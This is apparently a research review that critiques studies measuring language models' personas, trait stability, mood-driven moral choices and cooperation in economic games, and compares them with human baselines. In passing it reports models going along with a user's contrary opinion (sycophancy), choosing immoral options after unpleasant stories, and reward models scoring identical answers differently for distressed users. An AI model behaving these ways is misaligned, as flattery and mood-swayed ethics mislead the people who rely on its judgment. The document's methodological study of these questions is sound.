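| Source of variation | Assigned ADHD personas (2026) | Police personas in judgment scenarios (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | 92.3% | 3.75% |
| Scenario | Not varied | 38.93% |
| Model | 0.3% | Not separated |
| Prompt format | 0.5% | Not separated |
| Residual | 6.8% | 57.32% |

In *Stable Personas*, the source of the ADHD figures, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) told seven models to act as a person with low, moderate or high signs of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, or gave them no persona. They wrote each persona in three equivalent formats and ran each combination 50 times. In each run, the model wrote a first-person account of a working day and filled in an ADHD questionnaire scored from 0 to 36. The average self-reported score was 1.2 for the low persona, 18.5 for the moderate one and 29.0 for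 the high one. When three of the seven models rated the written accounts without seeing the persona instructions, persona still explained 89.5 percent of the variance.

The personas account for most of the variance partly because they covered most of the scale. Calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, the persona share would be about 94 percent for the three assigned personas and about 71 percent for the moderate and high ones alone. The situation hardly varied, because every model had the same task. The personas also described the same symptoms that the questionnaire measures. A high share here means that the models followed the description reliably, but it isn't evidence that a model told to be generous would be generous in many kinds of situation.

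Longer conversations showed some changes that a single task misses. Over 18 turns of neutral chat, the high persona's questionnaire answers barely changed, but the raters' scores for its behaviour fell by 3.5 points between the sixth turn and the last.

*Measure what Matters* (Yost, Jain and colleagues, 2025) used nearly the opposite design to the ADHD study, with fairly similar personas and very different situations. The personas were all police officers, with different backgrounds and styles of policing, such as "Enforcer" and "Reciprocator". The scenarios ranged from mental health crises to paperwork and differed in urgency, threat and ambiguity. Each offered six reasonable courses of action, one for each trait in a standard personality model. Because of this design, persona was bound to explain less than in the ADHD study.

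The personas' influence may still be larger than their share of the variance, because the calculation left the interaction between persona and scenario in the residual. An Enforcer who is stricter than his colleagues at traffic stops but milder over paperwork shows an if-then pattern, and the 57 percent in the residual may include many such patterns. Yost and colleagues therefore call the persona share a conservative lower bound. They add that the residual isn't just noise, because only 5.3 percent of combinations ended in a tie when they ran each one five times and kept the most common answer.

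That is weak evidence, because five runs split between two answers can't tie. If the model picks one answer 60 percent of the time and the other 40 percent, the less likely answer will win about 32 percent of the five-run votes. So the residual mixes lasting patterns and chance in unknown proportions, and separating them requires the answers from the individual runs.

The numbering of the answers may also have affected these shares. The six answers have no natural order, but calculating a variance requires numbers, and different numberings would give different shares. Elsewhere in their analysis, Yost and colleagues numbered the answers from 0 to 5 in alphabetical order of the traits, from agreeableness to openness. Applying those numbers to their published answer frequencies gives a variance of 2.37, very close to the 2.40 they divided into shares, so they probably used the same numbers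 here. If so, switching from agreeableness to openness counted as 25 times as much variation as switching from agreeableness to conscientiousness.

A persona share of 92 percent and one of under 4 percent are therefore compatible, even for the same model. We also can't tell from them which is closer to the figure for people. That comparison requires personas that differ from one another about as much as the people in the human sample do, and situations that differ about as much as those in the human study.

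### When the units don't match

Yu and colleagues designed *PTCBENCH* to compare models with people directly. The benchmark gives a model the same personality questionnaire before and after the prompt describes a place or life event. The human figures for places come from Matz and Harari's *Personality–Place Transactions* (2020). According to Stanford News (2020), the study's 2,350 college students answered short surveys several times a day for two weeks about where they were and how they felt.

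In the benchmark's main table, the average effect of location on people ranges from 0.32 in a vehicle to 0.80 at a bar. The effects on the four models range from 0.02 to 0.08, so location seems to change people far more than models. But the text describes rises of up to 10 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and a drop of nearly 20 for AutoGen, an agent framework that isn't in the table. Someone who read only the text would conclude that models are less stable than people.

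Different scales could explain part of this. The questionnaire asks 12 questions about each trait, with answers from 1 to 5, so a trait score can be a total between 12 and 60 or an average between 1 and 5. A shift of 10 points in the total is a shift of only 0.83 in the average. The appendix defines the trait score as an average, but the results section reports scores such as 28 and 50, which must be totals. Neither section states which scale the human figures use.

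But no conversion between these scales makes the table match the text. According to the text, Gemini's openness and extraversion rose in every location, but in the appendix's detailed table both fell in every location, by between 0.03 and 0.17. Changing the scale can't turn a rise into a fall, and even the largest of these falls would lower the total by only about 2 points.

Even if the scales matched, the estimate would be too uncertain to support a conclusion. Gemini's openness shifted by −0.03 at a bar, with a standard error of 0.33, so the 95 percent range runs from about −0.69 to 0.62. That range includes both zero and the human effect of 0.46.

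For life events, *PTCBENCH* uses a standardised mean change, which is the difference between the scores before and after, divided by a standard deviation. This removes the problem of totals and averages, but the divisor can mean different things. In a human study it largely reflects how much people differ from one another. For a model it may reflect only how much repeated runs differ, which at a temperature of 0.2 is very little. If a divorce lowers extraversion by 5 points in both people and a model, the standardised change is about −0.6 for people with a standard deviation of 8, but −10 for a model whose runs have a standard deviation of 0.5. *PTCBENCH* reports a change in extraversion after a divorce of −18.5 for Gemini and −0.02 for people, but the gap could come largely from the divisor.

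A more basic problem is that some of the models' changes are nearly fixed multiples of the human ones. Claude Sonnet 4's change is about 1.3 times the human change for openness at all six life events, 1.4 times for conscientiousness and 1.5 times for extraversion, with small departures that rounding explains. Agreeableness and neuroticism follow the same pattern, and so does GPT-OSS-120b, with other multipliers. Separate measurements of people and two models are unlikely to line up this closely by chance. Unless someone can explain the pattern, those columns shouldn't count as evidence about either model.

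Two parts of the procedure also make the results hard to interpret. When repeated runs disagreed too much, the researchers ran them again until the scores were reliable enough, which removes some of the instability the test should measure. And before the second questionnaire, the prompt showed the model its earlier scores, which encourages it to repeat its answers, and said that the place and event "might subtly influence" its reactions, which encourages it to change them. The students, by contrast, were physically in the bar or the library, often by choice, and reported a passing state rather than retaking a test of their general personality.

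Yu and colleagues describe their comparison with people as qualitative. The location results may not support even a qualitative comparison, because the table and the text disagree about which way the models moved. A usable comparison would give people and models the same questions, report both results on the original scale, and use the same standard deviation for both if it standardises them.

### One model is not a population

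Running one configured model 1,000 times gives a precise estimate of its behavior, but the model is still one individual. The runs are like 1,000 observations of one student, not observations of 1,000 students. Suppose a model playing the dictator game gives nothing in 36 percent of its runs and half the money in 17 percent. These frequencies match the human ones, but the human ones come from many different people, while the model is one player that is selfish in some runs and fair in others.

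Adding more models is of limited help because developers train them on much of the same text, so seven models may resemble one another more than seven strangers do. In the ADHD study, the choice of model explained less than 1 percent of the variance in self-reports. Writing more personas adds individuals, but they differ only in the ways the writer chose. The most defensible sample for a claim about deployed systems would be the system prompts that operators use.

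Researchers can measure a single model's consistency without a population. Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, define a trait as a score for behaviour over a chosen range of inputs, such as the percentage of truthful answers to a set of questions. They measure how consistently a model has the trait by the average squared deviation of its scores from that value. In one experiment, they drew 100 questions from a set about attitudes to LGBTQ people, calculated the percentage of hostile answers, and repeated this 100 times. GPT-4 was the least hostile model and the most consistent.

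The two findings are partly the same. In random samples of 100 answers, the percentage that are hostile will have a standard deviation of about 5 points if half of the model's answers are hostile, but only about 2 points if 5 percent are. Models near the end of a scale, like the stingy prompt C in the invented example, look steady partly because they have little room to vary. Ward and colleagues state that their measure also depends on the range of inputs, so a tester has to include the changes of situation that matter for the claim.

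### Experiments the model may have read about

The best human baselines come from famous experiments, and a model's training data may well include reports of them. A model that cooperates more in the Community Game than in the Wall Street Game could be reacting to the names as people do, or reproducing a result from a textbook. Yost and colleagues raise the same concern about personality questionnaires, citing work by Han and colleagues on contamination.

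A tester can check whether a model is repeating what it learned about a published experiment by also running a disguised version, which keeps the experiment's structure but changes everything that would identify it. The dictator game, for example, could become a task in which one department of a company divides a leftover budget with another, using unusual amounts instead of ten dollars. If the model shows the human effect only in the published version, it is probably repeating what it learned. Showing the effect in both versions is better evidence that it is not, though the model may still have recognised the familiar structure under the new story.

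Another check is to change the payoffs. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of $5, $3, $1 and $0, raising the reward for mutual cooperation from $3 to $6 makes cooperating the better choice against someone who cooperates. A model that still says defecting is always better is reciting the standard analysis.

Disguising a test makes the comparison with people harder, because the published human result was obtained with the original wording. A department with a leftover budget may follow different norms from a student with ten dollars, so a difference between the model and the published result could come from the new story. It is safest to give the disguised version to a sample of people as well, in the same written form that the model receives.

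## What tests of models' traits and moral judgments have found

Published tests of models' character seem to contradict one another. In some, a paragraph about a smelly stranger changes a model's moral choice. In others, a model playing a character answers almost identically whatever situation the researchers put that character in. Either result could count against models, since people's conduct varies within certain limits and a model's can vary too much or too little to fall within them.

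Most of these tests used models from 2024 and early 2025. The newest named test subject is Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic released in October 2025, so the figures may not hold for models released in 2026. The researchers rarely tested people alongside the models, so the human figures usually have to come from other studies.

### What models report and what they do

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) first tested six small open models, each before and after post-training. Each version filled in two questionnaires. One was the Big Five Inventory, a standard measure of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to be anxious and moody). The other measured self-regulation (controlling oneself and keeping to goals). The researchers collected 27 answers to every item by asking it three times under each combination of three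 ordinary system prompts and three temperatures.

Han and colleagues found that models' answers were steadier after post-training on five of the six traits, all except agreeableness. The spread of answers fell by 40 percent for the Big Five and 45 percent for self-regulation, though another summary in the paper gives 60 to 66 percent. The questions stayed the same, so this is a result about stability. The nearest human figure is the 61 percent of variance in survey answers that persists over about four weeks. The two can't be compared directly, because the paper reports how much the spread shrank, not what share of the variation lasted. Part of the fall may also have little to do with personality, since a model without post-training hasn't learned to answer questions and its ratings might scatter for that reason alone.

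The researchers then gave behavioural tasks to 12 post-trained models, the six small ones and six larger ones, including GPT-4o (2024), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) and Qwen3 235B (2025). To measure risk-taking, they used a card game in which the model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some would lose it points. They measured social bias with an association test. They assessed honesty by whether the model's confidence matched its accuracy and whether that confidence stayed consistent when the model reviewed its answer. To test sycophancy, the tendency to go along with the user, they had the model answer a moral dilemma, then presented the dilemma again, preceded by a user's contrary opinion.

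About 24 percent of the links between a self-reported trait and behaviour on a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52 percent were in the direction research on people predicts, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

The 24 percent is less bad than it sounds, because even in people an extraversion questionnaire correlates at only 0.18 with behaviour at a single moment. If 27 people filled in a questionnaire and did one task, and the true correlation was 0.18, the result would be significant in the expected direction only about 14 percent of the time. But it would have the expected sign about 81 percent of the time, and a significant result would almost never have the wrong sign. The 52 percent is therefore more informative. Some models' descriptions of themselves do seem to be related to their behaviour, but the direction of that relationship can't be predicted from how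 the traits work in people.

Larger models did better. Counting every link, significant or not, between 43 and 50 percent had the same sign as in people for the smaller Llama and Qwen models (from Meta and Alibaba). The share was 64 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68 percent for GPT-4o and 82 percent for Qwen3 235B, the only model clearly above chance. The rough human benchmark is 81 percent, so the best large model looks much like people and the small ones don't. It is therefore fair to say that self-reports don't predict behaviour in small models from 2024, but doubtful for large models from 2025.

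The comparison also has a weakness that affects every model. Studies of people test whether those who report more extraversion take more risks than others do. Han and colleagues analyzed each model separately, testing whether it took more risks under the prompts and settings where it happened to report more extraversion. This is closer to testing whether a man gambles more on days when he ticks "strongly agree" instead of "agree". Post-training had also made the self-reports steadier, which left less variation for predicting behavior. Comparing the models with one another would match the human research better, but 12 models, several from the same developer, are a very small sample.

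### Telling a model to be agreeable

Han and colleagues next gave the models an agreeable persona, built from words that describe agreeable people, and tested whether they could tell from a model's output that the persona was in the prompt. Self-reported agreeableness strongly predicted the persona, with a coefficient of 3.95, meaning that a rise of one standard deviation multiplied the odds that the persona was present by about 52 (e to the power 3.95). Sycophancy barely predicted it, with a coefficient of 0.03, which raises the odds by 3 percent.

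These coefficients measure how well an output reveals the persona, not how far the persona moved self-reports and conduct. The researchers worded the persona in three ways, and the coefficient for sycophancy ranged from −0.05 to 0.32 depending on the wording. The highest was statistically significant, so one version probably did make the models somewhat more compliant. A persona high in self-regulation similarly changed what the models reported but not how many cards they turned over.

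Similarly, an actor can answer a questionnaire in character but play cards as he normally would. The human baselines given earlier don't measure this, because psychologists mostly study the personalities people have, not ones they are told to adopt. Testers therefore can't tell from a questionnaire whether a persona affects a model's decisions.

### Unpleasant stories before a moral choice

In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues took short stories that human readers had rated for pleasantness and rewrote them in the second person. In a pleasant story, you have a quiet Saturday breakfast with the newspaper; in a neutral one, you brush out a stiff hairdo after a party; and in an unpleasant one, a drunk who smells of urine grabs your sleeve outside a railway station. They left out extreme events, such as a death in the family, because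 these might excuse someone from their usual duties.

Each story was followed by the word "Later" and a moral question. The main test had 687 clear scenarios, such as whether to help or ignore a hit-and-run victim, and 680 dilemmas in which either choice breaks some moral rule. The model had to answer A or B. The researchers read each answer's probability directly from the network and presented the options in both orders, so sampling noise and a preference for the first option cannot explain the results.

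The table shows the average probability of the moral choice in the clear scenarios. The last column shows the difference between pleasant and unpleasant stories as a correlation, calculated by treating each probability as a share of runs.

| Model and year of release | No story | Pleasant | Neutral | Unpleasant | Correlation, pleasant against unpleasant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B (2024) | 96.2% | 74.7% | 75.7% | 66.5% | 0.09 |
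| Qwen3 4B (2025) | 98.0% | 99.1% | 98.8% | 86.1% | 0.25 |
| Gemma 3 4B (2025) | 97.6% | 98.1% | 97.9% | 95.8% | 0.07 |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 98.8% | 0.05 |

The best-known result is the drop of about 30 percentage points for Llama 3.2 3B, a model with 3 billion weights. But a neutral story about brushing hair accounts for more than 20 of those points, and a story about a pleasant breakfast produced a slightly larger drop than the neutral one. So adding a long paragraph affected this model more than the paragraph's mood did. The stories averaged 941 characters, while each scenario gave only one short sentence of context and two options. Long text disrupting a small model's answers is a problem for anyone deploying it, but it isn't much like a bad mood leading a person to leave papers on the floor.

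Qwen3 4B was the most sensitive to mood alone. Its correlation of 0.25 is close to the 0.26 that Richard and colleagues give for the general effect of good mood on helping. However, the human experiments mostly compared a good mood with an ordinary one, so the matching comparison for models is between pleasant and neutral stories. That difference had little effect on the models. The largest gain was Qwen3 4B's 2.2 points in the ambiguous dilemmas, a correlation of about 0.02. Unpleasant stories had a larger effect. Among the helping experiments, only the lawnmower study provides a human figure for an unpleasant influence. Its result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.65, but it is a single study, and it used a real noise and a real man on the ground.

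These figures suggest that the models aren't more easily swayed by mood than people are. The comparison is loose, though, because reading about a bad smell is different from smelling one. Giving people the same stories and questions would settle the matter and would be inexpensive.

### Judging other people

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues also asked models to judge what others had done. On 500 questions of the form "Is this wrong?", the three small models were more likely to answer "It's wrong" after an unpleasant story. Qwen3 4B gave that answer a probability of 12 percent with no story, 17 percent after a neutral one and 33 percent after an unpleasant one. Neutral stories had the largest effect on GPT-4.1, raising the probability from 29 to 35 percent, while unpleasant ones raised it to 33 percent. The researchers liken the general pattern to experiments in which disgusting stimuli made people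 disapprove more of gay marriage, but they don't give the human effect sizes needed for a comparison.

Their third test used 250 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were at fault. The researchers report that unpleasant stories made models more likely to blame everybody involved, by up to 7 points. In the same results, some models also blamed the writer of the post less often, and this change was much larger. Qwen3 4B blamed the writer 49 percent of the time with no story, 22 percent after a neutral story and 12 percent after an unpleasant one. Llama 3.2 3B's rate fell from 47 percent to 29 percent after an unpleasant story. The claim that bad moods make models harsher therefore holds for short questions, but not for some models on long ones.

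GPT-4.1's verdicts on these posts changed little. Compared with no story, they didn't shift significantly in any category, and neither did its choices in the ambiguous dilemmas.

### Do size and training explain the gap?

GPT-4.1's small change is weaker evidence than the table suggests that bigger or better-trained models resist the influence of irrelevant stories. GPT-4.1 starts at 99.8 percent, and that close to the end of the scale, a large relative change can be a small one in percentage points. Compared with neutral stories, unpleasant ones raised its probability of choosing the immoral option from 0.36 to 1.25 percent, which is about three and a half times as high. Llama 3.2 3B's probability rose from 24.3 to 33.5 percent, or 1.4 times as high. In a million clear choices, GPT-4.1 would choose the immoral option about 8,900 more times after unpleasant stories than after neutral ones.

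In the ambiguous dilemmas, all four models' figures had plenty of room to rise or fall. Compared with neutral stories, unpleasant ones lowered the figure by 5.5 points for Qwen3 4B, 2.4 for Gemma 3 4B, 1.7 for GPT-4.1 and 1.0 for Llama 3.2 3B.

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues tested the effects of size and training by comparing larger and smaller models from the same family, and versions with and without instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. Larger models were more sensitive in some families, and tuned models were in some cases, but neither pattern held across families. All of these models were small, so the comparison can't explain why GPT-4.1, a commercial model from OpenAI, behaved differently, and the available evidence doesn't identify a cause.

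Telling models to ignore irrelevant circumstances didn't reliably reduce the effect, and increased it for Gemma and Llama. Letting a model reason before answering reduced the effect in clear scenarios but didn't remove it. Qwen3 4B's written reasoning may explain why the effect remained. After a story about a messy roommate, the reasoning included "maybe the user is in a bad mood" and the question of what such a person was likely to do.

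That reasoning treats the question as a request to predict somebody's behaviour. The prompt invites this by telling a story about "you" and asking what "you" would do. If the model is predicting what an irritated person would do, its answers may change because people's would, even if the picture of human behaviour behind them is fairly steady. A tester could distinguish this from a change in the model's own dispositions by asking what the right choice is, or by giving the model a real task instead of an imagined one.

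### Characters that change too little

Two studies from the University of Vermont conclude the opposite, that models playing characters vary less than people. Both use the same data on human behaviour. For *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues collected three posts from different forums by each of 1,667 Reddit users and scored them on 26 traits, values and attitudes. The average intraclass correlation was 0.27.

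This agrees with the 0.18 to 0.33 that psychologists found when people rated their own behaviour from moment to moment, but the agreement is probably a coincidence. Averages of three random scores have a third of the variance of the scores themselves, so a calculation that doesn't correct for this would attribute a quarter of the variance (1/3 divided by 1 + 1/3) to lasting differences even if every score were random. All 26 scales were between 0.25 and 0.30. Harry, Ngong and colleagues took this uniformity as evidence that they weren't measuring noise, but the bias would also produce it. They acknowledge that their figure is probably an upper bound.

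In *Personas Are Not People*, Harry and Feng corrected the bias, and the average share of variation lying between people, across the Big Five, fell from about 0.27 to 0.013. The trait scores were too noisy to show most lasting differences, so the lower figure doesn't mean that only 1 percent of the variation in human behaviour lies between people. GPT-4o had assigned the scores from features that software extracted from each post, and scores for a single trait correlated at only 0.06 between two extraction methods. The scores do contain some information, since posts in a forum for suicidal people scored higher on neuroticism than posts in a general one. But neither 0.27 nor 0.013 is a sound human baseline, and the figures from self-ratings, 0.18 to 0.58 depending on the sample, are safer.

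Harry and Feng used these users to test Claude Haiku 4.5. They described each person to the model, which then rated that person on the Big Five in each of the three forums. When the prompt gave only a fixed persona, the share of variation that lay between personas was 0.91. When the prompt also named the forum, the share was 0.80. The second version is the fairer test, because the model can hardly adapt a character to a forum that the prompt doesn't mention. Its 0.80 is far above the 0.013 in the study's own human data and well above 0.58, the highest human figure from self-ratings. A model with a fixed persona therefore appears to be more consistent than people, though by much less than the study's own comparison implies. The ratings describe a character and aren't choices with consequences, so the finding is limited to how models portray people.

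A third version first selected an identity to suit the forum, such as how that sort of person acts when asking for support, and told the model to act it out. The share fell to 0.285 on average. It was nearly 0.6 for agreeableness and conscientiousness and 0.02 for extraversion, and the corrected estimate for neuroticism was −0.25. None of the versions matched how particular users departed from the pattern for people like them. For every version, the correlation with those departures averaged below 0.03, and the test couldn't reliably detect anything smaller than 0.04. The simulated people had if-then patterns of the kind described earlier, but these didn't match the patterns of the individual users they represented.

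Harry and Feng also tried to reproduce a survey of 829 Black adults in the United States, who had rated advertisements for a clinical trial. With a fixed persona, the model rated an advertisement's appeal at about 2 out of 5 for people who distrusted the healthcare system, 3 for those who were neutral and 4 for those who trusted it, whatever the advertisement offered. Real respondents' ratings followed trust less closely. Those with high trust and those with low trust both tended to rate one advertisement, about managing blood pressure, less favourably than neutral respondents did.

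The fixed personas matched the direction of this pattern on five of six coefficients, but on none after the researchers added one neutral sentence naming the advertisement's theme. So the personas' overall level of enthusiasm was too rigid, while the finer pattern changed too easily. Measuring only one of these would have led a tester to the wrong conclusion about the other.

### Whether models are "state-blind"

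*Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* also reports an experiment that seems to show a lack of variation of another kind. Harry, Ngong and colleagues wrote six psychological profiles, including an anxious one that seeks reassurance and a driven one that seeks action. They put 127 questions about opinions and everyday dilemmas to GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, all from 2024, with each profile and with none. The answers' average similarity was 0.77 for Llama, 0.82 for GPT-4o and 0.85 for Qwen, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. Having a profile affected the models' answers, but the differences between profiles were not quite statistically significant.

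The researchers call the models "state-blind", meaning that they ignore the user's state of mind, and compare them to a professor who sends the same reply to a panicking student and a confident one. However, the system prompt told the model that it was the person in the profile, so the experiment had six characters answer each question. It didn't test how the model would treat six kinds of user or how one character would act in several situations.

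These similarities also have no comparable human figure. If two strangers are asked whether it is wrong to eavesdrop, their answers will score as similar on this measure even if one says yes and the other no, because both are about eavesdropping. The human 0.27 is a share of variance in trait scores, so it is no basis for judging whether a similarity of 0.82 is too high.

In a further experiment, the researchers did change the description of the user. They had three reward models, which are networks that rate answers for use in post-training, score one answer to each question. When the prompt described a distressed user, one reward model scored the same answers 0.76 standard deviations higher, and another scored them 1.12 lower. Harry, Ngong and colleagues argue that the quality of an answer shouldn't depend on who asked. This is in tension with their view that a good professor adapts to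 the student, since a brisk answer may be right for a confident student and wrong for a frightened one. Still, the two opposite shifts can't both be correct, and using either reward model would change how a developer's model treats anxious users without anyone having decided on that change.

### One personality in four conversations

In *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026) found the variation that the fixed personas in the Vermont experiment lacked. They prompted an agent to be high or low in one of the Big Five traits, using adjectives such as "kind" and "cooperative" or "harsh" and "hostile", and had it talk to a second agent with no assigned personality. The four settings were small talk, a dispute over a refund, a joint decision about which artworks to save from a fire, and comforting someone in distress. They don't name the model, so readers can't date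 the result.

Another language model rated each conversation for personality. Agents with the high and low prompts differed most in small talk and in the artworks task, and less in the refund dispute and in comforting. In the two tasks that called for a decision, the researchers also recorded how often the agents reached agreement:

| Trait in the prompt | Refund dispute, high / low | Artworks task, high / low |
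|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0% / 0% | 90% / 50% |
| Conscientiousness | 10% / 0% | 50% / 60% |
| Extraversion | 10% / 20% | 80% / 40% |
| Agreeableness | 20% / 0% | 90% / 70% |
| Neuroticism | 0% / 10% | 90% / 30% |

Averaged over the ten prompts, agreement was 7 percent in the dispute and 65 percent in the artworks task. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.60 between the task and the outcome, compared with 0.36 to 0.42 in the classic experiments that Funder and Ozer converted. The higher figure isn't evidence that the situation affected the agents more than it affects people, because a dispute over money and a shared rescue of artworks differ far more than two versions of one experiment. Human pairs would presumably also agree more often in the artworks task. The rates for individual prompts are rough, since all are multiples of 10, which suggests about ten conversations per prompt.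 In the dispute, the difference between a rate of 0 and a rate of 20 percent could be two conversations.

Han, Kwon and Gratch conclude that the agents adapted to each setting as people do. Their results are compatible with that, but the study had no human participants, and a change that makes sense to an observer isn't necessarily one that people would make. Some of their data suggest otherwise. The outcomes of the agents' conversations varied with the task, but their use of positive emotion words depended almost entirely on the prompt. Agents with the agreeable prompt scored 10.3 for these words in small talk, the refund dispute and comforting, and 10.4 in the artworks task. Agents with the disagreeable prompt scored between 4.6 and 4.7 in all four. People would probably use fewer cheerful words when arguing about a refund than when chatting about hobbies.

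### Why the persona studies seem to disagree

The two persona studies can both be right, because they measured different things. Suppose a rater scores an agreeable character 5 for warmth in small talk and 4 in a dispute, and a disagreeable one 1 and 2. The gap between them shrinks from 4 points to 2, so their personalities show less in the dispute. Yet 90 percent of the variation is still between the two characters, because each one's score changes by only 1 point. A researcher who measured the gap would report that expression depends on the setting, while one who calculated the intraclass correlation would report that the characters hardly change.

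The tasks also differed. Claude Haiku 4.5 read at most the name of a forum before giving its ratings, whereas the agents in the four conversations had goals and a partner who could refuse them. A single line of context gives a model little to adapt to. People's behaviour in a forum also depends on who has replied and what happened that morning, but a model has that information only if the prompt includes it.

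A similar difference may explain why an agreeable persona changed conduct in the refund dispute but barely did so in *The Personality Illusion*. By the final turns of the dispute, agents prompted to be agreeable had given up more than 40 percent of their claim, while disagreeable ones mostly stayed below 10 percent. That experiment compared a kind character with a hostile one. *The Personality Illusion* compared an agreeable persona with the model's usual manner, which post-training had already made more agreeable, so the persona had less to add. Tests of whether a persona can alter a model's conduct should therefore compare it with its opposite as well as with no persona.

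### Looking for traits inside the network

Because models' conduct and self-reports differ so much, some researchers have looked for traits in the network's internal activity. In July 2026, Zhang, Wang and Su reported finding patterns that they could strengthen or weaken to change how a model responded to new situations. They studied only one model, with 8 billion parameters, and used a lenient rule to select which patterns to study, so their results are early evidence that such patterns exist, not a measure of how stable models are. Strengthening a pattern from outside is also more like adding a persona than observing a disposition the model already had.

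Shaw, Hahn and colleagues cite Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), who found patterns in a language model that tend to become active in situations associated with a given emotion. Patterns related to desperation may make a model more likely to act unethically. The unpleasant stories could affect moral choices by activating such patterns, but the experiment with the stories didn't measure the models' internal activity. Researchers could record this activity while a model reads each story, without altering it, and check whether it predicts which moral choices change. If a pattern predicted a model's choices across many stories and tasks, it would be better evidence of a lasting disposition than anything the model writes about itself.

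## What tests of models' fairness have found

Economic games allow a closer comparison with people than questionnaires or unpleasant stories, because a model can play the same game that people play, under the same descriptions. The useful questions about each result are whether the model's shift is larger than the human one, whether it goes in the same direction, and whether the new description changed what people would consider appropriate or only the wording. Most of the human figures again come from older experiments. None of the tests below uses the Wall Street and Community labels with a model.

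### Heads of state and friends

Lorè and Heydari (2023), in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, made an early attempt to separate the effects of a game's payoffs from those of the story around it. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 choose whether to cooperate in four games. One was the prisoner's dilemma. In another, the Prisoner's Delight, cooperating always gives the higher payoff, and in the remaining two the better choice depends on what the other player does. Each game came in five settings: a summit between heads of state, a meeting of two chief executives, a conference on environmental commitments, a talk between colleagues competing for a promotion, and a chat between friends. Each model made 300 choices in each of the 20 combinations of game and setting.

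GPT-4 mostly followed the payoffs, but it always cooperated when the players were friends, whatever the game. LLaMA-2 responded to both the game and the setting. GPT-3.5 usually defected, even in the Prisoner's Delight.

GPT-3.5 was only more sensitive to context than to the game, though Lorè and Heydari describe it as highly sensitive to context. They scored how much each game and each context improved a prediction of the model's choices. These scores add up to the fit of the whole prediction, and a perfect fit would be 1.

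| Model | Total for the four games | Total for the five settings | Overall fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| LLaMA-2 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.46 |

GPT-3.5's choices therefore depended very little on either. Its defections also may not reflect selfishness, because in one explanation it wrote that 2 points was higher than 3.

In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 mostly defected in several settings but always cooperated when the players were friends. This difference is far larger than the roughly 15-point increase in people's cooperation from a friendly name, but friendship is a reason to cooperate, and people would presumably shift the same way. GPT-4's explanation also described the friendship as the players' "ultimate goal", so the setting probably changed what the player was supposed to want.

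These cooperation rates are a poor guide to a model's character. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) lists an experiment by Brookins and DeBacker in which GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65 percent of single-round prisoner's dilemmas, compared with 37 percent for people. The same model looked rather hostile when the prompts and payoffs were different.

### Allies and enemies

For *Framing the Game* (Robinson and Burden, 2025), Llama 3.3 70B wrote 6,000 stories with the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. The stories covered ten topics, were set in a real or imaginary world, and had a partner who was an ally, an enemy or neither. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama itself then chose whether to cooperate in each story. GPT-4o cooperated with allies 72 percent of the time and with enemies 44 percent. Llama's rates were 54 and 40 percent.

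The direction again makes sense, since an ally is more likely to cooperate in return. The effect of the topic is harder to interpret. Llama cooperated in 75 percent of stories about twenty-first-century world politics but only 26 percent of those about sport. The stories left out the numerical payoffs, so the stakes could vary between stories. In Robinson and Burden's example, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank must decide how to lend to developing countries, and "cooperating" means attaching strict conditions to the loans. A model that chooses flexible terms on the grounds that they help poor countries counts as defecting.

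The same problem affects the most dramatic result. In stories about allies in fifth-century politics, GPT-4o cooperated 98 percent of the time when the setting was the real world and 37 percent when it was an imaginary one. The other two models' cooperation rates fell by a similar amount. All three models read the same stories, so the most likely explanation is that Llama wrote rather different dilemmas for the two worlds.

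Robinson and Burden also presented every story twice, swapping which option was A and which was B. This changed only the wording, but it reversed the choice in 15 percent of cases for Llama and Claude and 21 percent for GPT-4o. Some of these reversals are sampling noise. If GPT-4o picked its preferred option 88 percent of the time in every story, chance alone would reverse 21 percent of its choices. But part of the effect is real, because cooperation usually fell when it was listed second, and for GPT-4o it fell by more than 30 percentage points in five of the sixty combinations. There is no human figure for the same stories.

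### Moral words and bullet points

People respond to words that carry a moral judgment. In *The power of moral words* (2019), dictators made an all-or-nothing choice described with one of six verbs, such as "steal" or "boost". The money was the same in every version. When the altruistic option meant boosting the other player, 5 percent chose it, compared with 29 percent when it meant not stealing. Dreber and her colleagues found no effect of neutral-sounding labels in the dictator game, so the verbs probably matter because people infer from "stealing" what others would think of the choice.

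*Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest* (2023) tested GPT-4's predictions of people's choices in the same six versions, so it measured the model's knowledge of people rather than its own fairness. GPT-4 predicted that 37 percent of people would boost and 55 percent would refuse to steal. That 18-point shift is in the same direction as the human shift of 24 points and a little smaller, but GPT-4 greatly overestimated people's generosity in both versions. It also failed to predict that "boost" would produce less altruism than "donate", "demand" or "take".

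*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which models played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma under either ordinary or moralised instructions. A closely related paper, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), gives the wording. The ordinary instructions call the options "Cooperate" and "Defect", while the moralised ones describe them as cooperating fairly or exploiting the other person for personal gain. Models cooperated more under the moralised wording, although the payoffs were identical.

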